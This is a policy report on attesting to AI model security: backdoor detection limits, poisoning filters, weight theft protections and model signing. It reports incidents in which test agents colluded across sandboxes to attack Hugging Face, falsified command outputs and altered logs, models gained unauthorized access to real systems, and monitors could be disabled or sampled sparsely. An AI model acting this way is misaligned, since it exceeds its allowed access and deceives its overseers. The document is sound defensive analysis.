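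Another construction can hide a backdoor even from that tester, in a simpler kind of learning where a program draws a large set of features at random and trains only a small classifier on them. The trainer plants the backdoor by tampering with the random draw, and it stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. This proof assumes that a certain problem from lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve.

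Together, these results mean that an attestation cannot claim that tests on a model's outputs establish it has no backdoor, because a backdoor could exist that those tests have no feasible chance of triggering. The results do not show that all backdoors are undetectable. The proof for an inspector with full access covers random-feature learning, whereas A's training adjusts every weight in a large network. It also requires an attacker who controls the randomness of training, which an outsider publishing web pages does not. Deriving the starting weights from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues' protocol does, would make this kind of tampering harder for an insider too.

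Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a large class of poisoning attacks cannot reach this level of secrecy. Let V(x) = 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker provides m training examples whose labels depend on V, and training produces a model that misbehaves when V(x) = 1. Let h(x) = 1 if the trained model misbehaves on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then h approximates V well, and the training program produced it from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples could run the same program and get an equally good approximation. If V were too hard for the defender to learn, the training program could not have learned it either, and the attack would have failed.

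Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no configuration produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Developer A won't have unless somebody has already noticed the misbehaviour. Kaneko proved that defenders can reconstruct a backdoor once they have examples of it, but not that they can discover one they don't suspect. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write directly to the weights.

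### What current scanners catch and miss

Microsoft built the scanner that comes closest to what PW.7.2.R1 recommends. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and they use this against the attacker:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often recites its poisoning examples, trigger included.
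2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary requests and measures three things: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the request, whether its answers become unusually predictable, and how much they change.
4. It ranks the candidates. An approximate match is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger.

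According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 1% chance that A's model contains such a backdoor. If the scanner performed as well on A's model, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.12%. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

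Several things limit how far those figures apply to A. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that it tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of A's. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor entered through supervised fine-tuning, whereas a poisoned web page enters during pretraining. The scanner also needs the weights, so B can run it on the 140 GB file, but a customer who can reach a model only over a network cannot. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet", saying that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds.

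Triggers based on meaning are much harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea that a backdoored model reveals its poisoned data, using a model built to misbehave when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as "the year is 2028" and assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

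Other tools score better because they start with more information. *LLM Forensics* (2026) worked with known triggers and separated triggered from ordinary requests almost perfectly by looking at internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have also recognised when a test backdoor fires, with near-perfect scores. B could use one as an alarm while its assistant is running, though an attacker who knew about the alarm might train the backdoor to avoid it. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

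The attestation has to split PW.7.2.R1 into at least two claims, because a malware scanner cannot detect behaviour learned in training. Otherwise, an officer could sign that A "scanned the model for malware and backdoors" when A had run only a malware scan.

### What an officer can and cannot sign

| Sentence | Can A's officer sign it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model has no backdoor." | No | No test can rule out every trigger |
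| "The training data contains no poisoned documents." | No | People read almost none of the data, and filters miss some kinds of poison almost entirely |
| "Safety training removed any backdoor." | No | Test backdoors have survived safety training |
| "A found no evidence of poisoning." | Only if it says where and how A looked | It is equally true of a company that never looked |
| "A ran this filter on every document and deleted what it flagged." | Yes | The filtering log shows it |
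| "The filter caught 930 of 1,000 planted documents of this kind." | Yes | An assessor can repeat the test |

The last sentence is the most useful to a buyer, and A has to do some work before it can sign it. A would write test documents of several known kinds, mix them into a copy of part of its data and count how many the filter catches. For the scanner, A would fine-tune copies of its model to contain backdoors of known kinds, fine-tune other copies on harmless data, and scan them all. This costs far less than pretraining. A could then sign something like this, in which all the figures are invented:

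> Before 11 January, Developer A ran poisoning filter 3.2 on every document it had collected for pretraining and removed the 101 million documents it flagged. In a test on 5 January, the filter caught 930 of 1,000 planted documents that pair a fixed trigger with gibberish, and 51 of 1,000 planted documents of the kind described in Annex 3. It flagged 1% of clean documents. From 20 to 27 February, Developer A ran backdoor scanner 1.4 on the release 1.0 weights identified in Annex 1, and the scanner reported no trigger. In altered copies of the same model, the scanner found 17 of 20 fixed-output backdoors and 1 of 20 backdoors with a topic as the trigger. It raised no alarm on 20 clean copies. These results do not rule out a backdoor in the model. Developer A keeps the flagged documents, the test documents and the scanner's output for three years after delivery.

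Keeping the flagged documents matters because, as Booth and colleagues note, a developer that can review its data later may be able to find the root cause of a problem. If a user discovers a trigger in 2028, A can search for it in both the data it kept for training and the flagged documents it removed.

An assessor should bring her own planted documents, because A could otherwise tune its filter to the test. She can also rerun the scan, which requires only the weights and the scanner. She should treat the rates as upper limits, since a real attacker will choose the kind of poison the filter handles worst.

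A's sales staff will object to a signed statement that its filter missed 949 of 1,000 documents, especially if a competitor writes "industry-leading protection against data poisoning" and gives no figures. The agency can remove that disadvantage by listing the kinds of poison and backdoor in the solicitation and requiring every bidder to report its rates for them. Attackers could also use the figures, so bidders can put them in a confidential annex.

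## Stating how the weights and the training environment are protected

The hardest backdoors to find come from attackers who control training or write directly to the weights. Whether anyone could have done that at Developer A depends on how A guarded its weight storage and training machines. The same precautions keep a thief from copying the model.

The generative AI profile covers protection of the weights and the training environment in four tasks, all high priority. The table separates what Booth and colleagues recommend from what they only ask developers to consider.

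| Task | Recommended | Only for consideration |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1 Store code with least privilege | Store weights, pipelines and reward models as securely as code; allow only indirect access to weights | Prevent all human access to weights; do all development in approved environments |
| PS.1.3 Protect weights | Keep weights apart from training data; monitor them continuously; add measures such as encryption and multi-party authorization | None |
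| PO.5.1 Separate and protect each environment | Limit what model users can consume; monitor training activity and changes to saved models; look for unencrypted passwords and keys | Separate execution environments from each other |
| PO.5.3 Monitor development environments | Watch every component that hosts a model or its data; raise an alert when activity passes a risk threshold | None |

Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access their work requires. With indirect access, an engineer can use a program to send the model a request or start a fine-tuning job, but cannot open or copy the weights file.

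PO.5.1 requires less than its title implies, because developers need only consider isolating execution environments from each other "to the extent feasible". If the agency wants A's crawler, training cluster and test machines on separate networks, it has to write that into the claim.

### Theft and tampering

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which is protection against theft, from integrity, which is protection against tampering. The two often need different controls. A cap on outgoing traffic slows a thief but does little against a tamperer, who sends data in. Comparing a file's hash with a recorded value exposes tampering but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

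Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring the integrity of all weights, but their confidentiality "for closed models only". Anyone can download published weights, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing the developer's copy. RAND, a research organisation, likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). Somebody could still replace the public file with an altered one before B downloads it, so B needs to check the file's hash and signature.

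A's model is closed, so the agency has a stake in both the confidentiality and the integrity of its weights, especially their integrity. A tampered model could mishandle the agency's documents directly. A thief with a copy of the weights could search for inputs that make B's assistant misbehave, and neither A nor B would notice the attempts.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the protection needed against one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

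| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; multi-party authorization |
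| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output; weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

Compliance with the SSDF is one of several dozen measures in SL2, a level that does not cover insiders. A company could therefore follow the SSDF, the framework behind the Common Form, and still be an easy target for one of its own employees.

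The levels describe protection against theft only. RAND left integrity out of its scope, so the agency cannot tell from a statement that A "meets SL3" whether somebody could have altered the model. RAND also cautions that its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An attestation that cites a level should therefore also list the measures.

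### Where developers say they stand

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that the company's current standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers.

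It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and two-party approval for access to weights. But it redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so an outside reader can't fully rely on any of the ten.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions RAND's SL4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, which apply, for example, to models that could automate AI research. For weapons-related risks, the company itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

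Google DeepMind raised its security target in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures to RAND's SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept a lower level that it judges adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similarly capable models elsewhere. The company could therefore follow its framework even if security were inadequate across the industry.

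Since a company can revise these policies, they are no substitute for a statement about particular weights and dates.

Work on SL5, the top level, has moved from a list of measures to a draft standard. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from AI companies, published a first version of the standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion to spend. The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

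The draft places every system that touches the weights in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It is written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 so that federal assessors would recognise its format.

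Defense suppliers have reason to follow this work because the US Congress wants the strictest tier under section 1513 to provide protection similar to that given to national security systems.

### Naming the attacker

If A names the attacker it prepared for, the agency can compare that with the attackers it worries about.

The attackers may differ for theft and tampering. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to steal A's model, which is modest by 2026 standards, but it might try very hard to plant a backdoor in an assistant that reads federal documents. A should therefore name one attacker for each.

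One objection is that no outsider can confirm that a system would resist an attack by a state. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a record with no known breaches is weak evidence. Tests by hired attackers also provide limited evidence. If five equally skilled teams try independently and all fail, A can be 95% confident only that such a team's chance of success is below about 45%. A state would also have tools that none of those teams had.

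Given the objection, the officer should not sign a claim that the weights are safe from states. The officer can still state which attacker A designed its protections for, which measures it put in place, and who tested them, with what access and for how long. An assessor can check all of these. The officer should also say which attackers A did not prepare for, as Anthropic did.

### What a 10 Mbit/s limit on outgoing traffic is worth

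Suppose A attests that it limited all traffic leaving its data centre to 10 megabits a second (Mbit/s). The 140 GB weights file is 1.12 × 10¹² bits, so copying it out would take

1.12 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 112,000 seconds, or about 31 hours

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, however they broke in. The officer can therefore sign the claim without guessing at the attacker's methods.

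But the thief may not need 140 GB. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times. This is far more than companies compress them for everyday use, because a thief can spend time and computing power restoring the model afterwards. They achieved 16-fold compression on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The higher ratios are less certain, although their results suggest that larger models compress better.

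Brown and colleagues estimate the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the copying takes. If p is 10%, a thief who needs 31 hours succeeds about 87% of the time. To cut that to about 5%, A has to stretch the copying to 28 days. The last column of the table shows the rate limit this would require, in kilobits a second (kbit/s).

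| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Limit that stretches it to 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 140 GB | 31 hours | 460 kbit/s |
| Weights cut from 16 bits to 4 | 35 GB | 7.8 hours | 120 kbit/s |
| A smaller version of the model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.1 hours | 46 kbit/s |
| Full weights compressed 16 times | 8.75 GB | 1.9 hours | 29 kbit/s |
| Full weights compressed 100 times | 1.4 GB | 19 minutes | 4.6 kbit/s |

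The tightest limit would be hard to operate under. If A ran the model for B and each of the million monthly answers had 2,000 characters, the answers alone would average about 6 kbit/s. Text compresses much better than weights do, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this difference to tighten limits without cutting off users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this control, with some calling it extremely useful and cheap and others calling it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Both views may be right, depending on where the limit applies. A training cluster has no customers, so A can set a far lower limit there than on machines that answer requests, and it should attest to the two limits separately.

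To show that the limit was in force from 12 January to 3 March, A would need:

- **A list of every link out of the data centre**, including those for remote maintenance, which the assessor compares with the cables she finds. Ten links with a limit of 10 Mbit/s each would cut the 31 hours to about three.
- **The limiter's settings and a log of every change to them.** If someone lifted the limit on a link that can carry 10,000 Mbit/s, the whole file could leave in under two minutes. A limit built into hardware is better evidence than a software setting, because an intruder who controls A's software can't raise it.
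- **Traffic counts for every minute**, both from A and from its internet provider. Daily totals are too coarse, since a 35 GB copy sent in half a minute adds only 3.2 Mbit/s to the day's average.
- **A test.** The assessor tries to send out a 10 GB file of random data, which should take at least 2.2 hours. SP 800-53 already includes a control that calls for regular tests of this kind.

A also has to account for its own large transfers. Sending the weights to B would have used the whole limit for 31 hours, so A would probably have delivered them on an encrypted drive. Drives need a separate log, because a network limit does not stop an employee from carrying one out of the building. If the backup copy of 9 February stayed inside the data centre, it won't appear in the traffic counts, and the assessor has to look for it in the weights store's log.

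### AI agents inside the development environment

RAND's attacker classes describe people and organisations. Developers now also give broad access to their development environments to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026, some of those agents crossed boundaries that their developers had relied on.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated with Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed-off test environments, exchanged messages through an internal service they could all reach. About 700 of them joined the attack.

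An officer who had looked only at the network plans might have attested in good faith that each agent worked in its own environment. A claim that two environments are separate therefore has to list everything they share.

In more than 7% of the transcripts from the incident, the investigators found command outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the ones they saw were tests that were easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, but the investigators did not see agents change the original source of the transcripts. A log supports an attestation only if no agent could write to it. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards had worked and how far the compromise went, so their findings can't support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

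According to Greenblatt, OpenAI itself told the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been exchanging messages on boards nobody had approved during training runs as early as May, and that the intrusion into the company's own systems did not end on 13 July. A statement limited to the week of a known incident would miss such activity, so A's claim about its agents should cover the whole training period.

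Separation can also fail at a supplier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in an outside party's test environment let them reach the internet. A's claim about its own environments would not cover a supplier's, so A should name every outside firm that ran the model before release.

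A claim that a developer "continuously monitors" should also state what share of activity is monitored. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors covered all output from some kinds of agent, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a monitor samples 0.2% of actions at random and an agent takes 100 harmful actions, there is an 82% chance that the monitor examines none of them. In one incident, an agent on a sensitive cluster deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes it was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm that. It also concedes that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and records from a monitor that an agent could disable would be poor evidence of what the agent did. The company's scaling policy sets a goal, called "eyes on everything",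 of logging all critical development work.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet fill this gap. It treats a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider but leaves measures aimed specifically at such a model to later versions.

A's officer could sign something like this, with invented details:

> From 12 January to 3 March, Developer A kept every copy of the release 1.0 weights in the data centre described in Annex 4, except the encrypted drive it gave to Integrator B. A hardware limiter held the data centre's total outgoing traffic to 10 Mbit/s. To protect the weights from theft by criminal groups and its own employees, Developer A carried out every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark except the five listed in Annex 5. To protect them from tampering by the same attackers, it allowed only its training and fine-tuning programs to write to the weights store. It does not claim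 that these measures would stop a state intelligence service. AI agents worked in 40 development environments, and Annex 6 lists every service that two or more of them could reach. No agent could change the logs that support this statement or switch off the program that checked every command the agents ran. Developer A will keep those logs for three years after delivery.

The assessor can test the sentence about shared services directly. In one environment, she runs a harmless program that leaves a note wherever it can write. She then runs a second program in another environment to look for the notes. If it finds one in a service that Annex 6 doesn't list, the claim is false. She will find only the shared services she thinks to try. A capable agent may find others, so A should repeat the test whenever it gives its agents a new model or tool.

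## Showing that the delivered model is the one attested

Every statement about training or protection that Developer A's officer could sign applies to release 1.0, which the attestation identifies by a hash. The agency uses an assistant that Integrator B built from that release and runs on B's servers. If B installed a different file or altered the right one, A's statements could all be true and still not describe the model that processes the agency's documents.

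The generative AI profile covers the first link in this chain under task PS.2.1. Booth and colleagues recommend that a developer provide hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, artifacts and documentation (R1), and digital signatures for changes to the model (R2). A hash alone would satisfy R1. But an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it too, so the agency should ask for signatures throughout.

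### Signing a model and checking the signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe one signature that covers all the files in a release. Developer A would use it as follows:

1. A's program computes a hash of every file: the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
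2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It computes a signature from the manifest and A's private key, a secret number that only A should hold.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file and leaves the model files as they were.

Integrator B then checks the release:

1. B confirms that the signer is A, using a public key or identity written into the contract. A key that arrived with the download would prove nothing.
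2. B's program tests the signature against the manifest and the public key. If anyone has changed a character of the manifest, the test fails.
3. The program hashes the files on B's disk and compares the results with the manifest.

The last step takes a few minutes for 140 GB. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises checking the file straight after download and again just before loading the model, because somebody could alter it on B's disk.

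The manifest also protects against changes that a hash of the weights would miss. A different tokenizer or settings file can change the model's answers while the 140 GB weights file stays the same. Annex 1 of A's attestation should therefore give the hashes of both the manifest and the weights.

A valid signature proves that someone with A's private key signed this exact list of files, and that B's copies match it. A model that was poisoned before it was signed will still pass this check, and CoSAI cautions that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

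A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before A signed. CoSAI favours certificates that expire quickly and mentions SolarWinds as a case of leaked signing keys, but SolarWinds itself signed the altered build with its valid certificate, so a short-lived certificate would not have helped. CoSAI's advice to sign as early as possible is more useful here. A had the release 1.0 weights by 20 February, when it began its backdoor scan, and delivered them on 3 March. It should sign them by 20 February so that B can tell whether anyone changed the files between then and delivery.

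CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". It gives no legal argument for this, and a signature could help a plaintiff by proving which file the producer shipped.

Cost is a weak reason for not signing models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has adopted the same signing format.

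### Signed records of the training run

The signature connects the file to A, but not to the training run of 12 to 24 January that A's officer described. To connect the file to that run, A needs a signed record, made by a machine during the run, that lists the run's inputs and outputs.

The usual standard for such records in ordinary software is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which Booth and colleagues name in PS.3.2 as one way to share provenance. SLSA has three build levels above zero. At level 1, there is a record of how the file was built. At level 2, a hosted build platform produces and signs that record, so a programmer cannot simply write it by hand. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and prevents the code being built from accessing the signing key.

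If A treats its training run as a build, level 3 would require the cluster's scheduling system to sign the record with a key that neither the training program nor any other job can reach. Level 3 is worth asking for, but it has two gaps. SLSA still requires only a best effort at listing all the inputs, so the record cannot establish that A used "no other data". The buyer also has to trust the platform, because an intruder who controls the scheduler can make it sign a false record.

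A trusted execution environment reduces the second problem. This is a protected area of a processor that can sign a report of which code it ran on which inputs. The processor's maker gives each chip a secret key and vouches for it with a certificate. When a program loads, the chip hashes it. The program hashes its inputs and outputs, and the chip signs all the hashes together. A verifier checks the certificate and compares the program's hash with that of a reviewed version. The two hashes will differ if an administrator has altered the program.

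*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this to a sequence of steps from data preparation to deployment. Each step runs in a trusted execution environment and produces a signed record, which includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs. The records go into a log where new entries can be added but any later edit is detectable. A verifier can trace the records back from the finished model, and a missing or reordered step breaks the chain of hashes.

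*Laminator* (2024) describes a similar system that produces signed evidence for individual facts about a model, such as its accuracy on a named test set or the dataset it was trained on.

| Design and task | Added time |
|---|---|
| Atlas: fine-tuning | Under 8% |
| Laminator: measuring a property of a dataset | 0.36–2.05% |
| Laminator: training a model | Up to 0.32% |
| Laminator: measuring accuracy | Up to 0.35% |
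| Laminator: answering one request | 39–3,955% |

If the Atlas figure held for A, the twelve-day run would take up to one day longer, far less than zero-knowledge proofs would add. But Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary and ran them on small fine-tuning jobs. The largest model in the Laminator tests had 14.7 million parameters, nearly 5,000 times fewer than A's. The Laminator percentages also leave out the overhead of running inside a protected area.

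Both designs were built around Intel processors, whereas A trains on thousands of specialised chips. In 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledged a gap in support for such reports from graphics chips and other accelerators. Until A can cover its whole cluster, its officer should list which steps ran in a protected area. Data preparation is a good place to start, since much of it runs on ordinary processors.

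### The AI bill of materials

Signatures and training records cover particular files and runs. B and the agency also need an inventory that links these files and runs, so that they can look up whether A used a public dataset when someone reports that it was poisoned.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with agencies from more than a dozen countries, sets the current baseline for ordinary software. It adds a hash for each component and a signature by whoever compiled the list, and it asks for a new list with every version or update. The list's author must also say whether any missing information is unknown or withheld. That distinction would suit A, which doesn't know the origin of 3% of its tokens and may refuse to name the publishers behind another 6%.

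CISA added no fields specific to AI, and it lets the compiler leave out "non-code files". A could argue that its weights are such files, much as it could under the Common Form. An agency should therefore also ask for the fields in the May guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). These fall into seven groups, with 13 fields for each model and 10 for each dataset. The table shows how A and B might fill in some of them.

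| G7 field | Entry for B's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model producer | Developer A for pretraining, Integrator B for fine-tuning |
| Model hash value and algorithm | SHA-256 hashes of A's release and of B's version |
| Model description, including lineage | Release 1.0 as the base; the AI models that wrote some of A's training text |
| Model training properties | Pretraining, fine-tuning on good answers, training with a reward model |
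| Dataset hash | The root that A published on 11 January |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection methods, filtering and labelling steps |
| Dataset sensitivity | Whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or national security material |

The G7 fields are voluntary, and most have no minimum level of detail. A could fill in "dataset provenance" with the words "web crawling" and a link. The group says the list is not enough by itself and has to feed into other security tools. The agency can make the list more useful by specifying in the order what detail it wants, and by having A's officer attest that the list with a given hash is accurate.

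CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX, both machine-readable, as the two widely used formats and advises organisations to accept either. The order should specify a recent version, because SPDX gained dedicated fields for AI models and datasets only in version 3.0, and CycloneDX gained model fields in version 1.5.

### When Integrator B compresses the weights

Suppose B wants to run the assistant on cheaper machines and compresses the weights from 16 bits to 4, a step called quantization. The program divides the weights into small groups and picks a scale s for each group. It stores each weight w as a whole number q between −8 and 7:

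q = round(w ÷ s)

When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 0.01. The file shrinks to about 35 GB, and its hash no longer matches the one A's officer signed for.

Compression also changes the model's answers, usually only a little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) could often detect compression to 8 or 4 bits from a few hundred short answers. Most of these changes may be harmless, but A ran its backdoor scan and other tests on the original weights. Someone who controlled training could even choose weights that behave well until they are rounded.

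A's attestation does not cover the compressed file. Its process claims remain true, since nothing B does in March can change how A filtered its data in January. B's job is to prove that its file descends from A's, and to repeat the tests whose results no longer apply. CoSAI likewise calls for a new signature after retraining, fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. B's officer could sign something like this, with invented details:

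> On 10 March, Integrator B fine-tuned the release 1.0 weights identified in Developer A's attestation on the 40,000 examples listed in Annex 1. On 14 March, it compressed the result from 16 bits to 4 with the program, version and settings in Annex 2. Annex 3 contains the signed manifests of the model before and after compression. From 16 to 20 March, Integrator B ran the backdoor scan and the tests in Annex 4 on the compressed model. The assistant has used no other model since 23 March.

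The compression, unlike A's pretraining, takes only hours to rerun, so the assessor can repeat it and compare the hashes. They should match if the program always performs its steps in the same order, so B should choose a program that does. The last sentence of the claim needs different evidence. The assessor can hash the files on B's servers during a visit, but she depends on B's deployment logs for the days between visits.

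### Which changes need a new attestation

The Common Form lets one attestation cover future versions of a product. For models, the order should instead limit each attestation to the manifests listed in it. The table lists the proposed response to each kind of change.

| Change | New hash? | What the order should require |
|---|---|---|
| B copies the same files to another server | No | B checks A's signature again |
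| B stores the same numbers in another file format | Yes | A signed record of the conversion, which an assessor can repeat |
| B compresses the weights | Yes | A new attestation from B, with the scan and tests repeated |
| B fine-tunes the model or adds extra weights | Yes | The same, plus claims about the new training examples |
| A releases new weights, even under the old name | Yes | New attestations from A and then from B |
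| B rewrites the system prompt or changes a filter | Not for the weights | Notice to the agency and repeated tests |
| B updates the software that runs the model | Not for the weights | Notice, and a comparison of answers before and after |

B might object that it adjusts the system prompt every week and can't get an officer to sign each time. For the last two kinds of change, the order could let B's deployment system sign a record of each change and its test results, and have the officer attest to the full list once a quarter. Changes to the weights are rarer and matter more, so the officer should sign each one.

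### Models that the buyer reaches only through an interface

If B had rented A's model over a network instead of receiving the file, it would have nothing to hash, and A could replace or compress the weights without B noticing. The agency has the same problem with B's assistant, which runs on B's servers.

The cheapest protection is version pinning, a contractual promise to keep serving one fixed version. A product name with a date in it is a start, but A decides what the name covers. The term should refer to the manifest:

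> Developer A shall answer every request from Integrator B with the files listed in Annex 1, without further compression and without added instructions. It shall give 60 days' notice before it replaces or withdraws those files. If it must act sooner to stop an attack, it shall give notice the same day.

A will want an end date because keeping old models running costs money. The larger weakness is that B cannot see a breach, so it needs a way to test the promise.

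Gao and colleagues designed a test for this. B sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy, and collects several answers to each from both. It scores the similarity of two answers y and y′ by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then computes

D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

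comparing only answers to the same prompt. If the same model is behind both, D should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, B shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" at random many times and recomputes D. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, B concludes that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It could also detect light fine-tuning and nearly always recognised a completely different model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and each check cost less than a dollar.

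A positive result doesn't prove cheating. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a buyer who tests once a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest providers also run the same model in many legitimate ways, and its test allows for this. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services in the study, and it detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for cents in fees.

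B's harder problem is getting reference answers to compare against, because A's weights are closed. B can save the model's answers on the day it accepts the model and compare later answers with them, as in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). This would reveal a later change, but not that A had served the wrong model from the start. A could solve this by letting the assessor run the model from the signed files on A's premises and collect reference answers there.

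*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one, so B should use prompts that look like its normal traffic. These tests are good at catching a supplier that cuts costs, but even with such prompts, a saboteur could pass them with a substitute that differs only when a secret trigger appears.

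A chip with a trusted execution environment could sign a report for each answer, stating that a model with the attested hash produced that output from that input. In the *Laminator* tests, the signature took about 30 milliseconds, which is a little over eight hours of computing for one million requests a month. The total overhead in those tests reached 3,955%, but this was relative to models that answered in fractions of a second. *Laminator* also hashed the whole model for every answer. At the speed it recorded, hashing 140 GB would take nearly four minutes, so A would have to hash the weights once, when it loads them, instead of for every answer.

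| Method | What B has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | A's word | Any breach A doesn't disclose |
| Comparing answers | The reference answers | Small changes, hidden triggers, selective substitution |
| Signed hardware reports | The chip's maker and whoever reviewed the program | Forged reports, if somebody extracts a chip's key |

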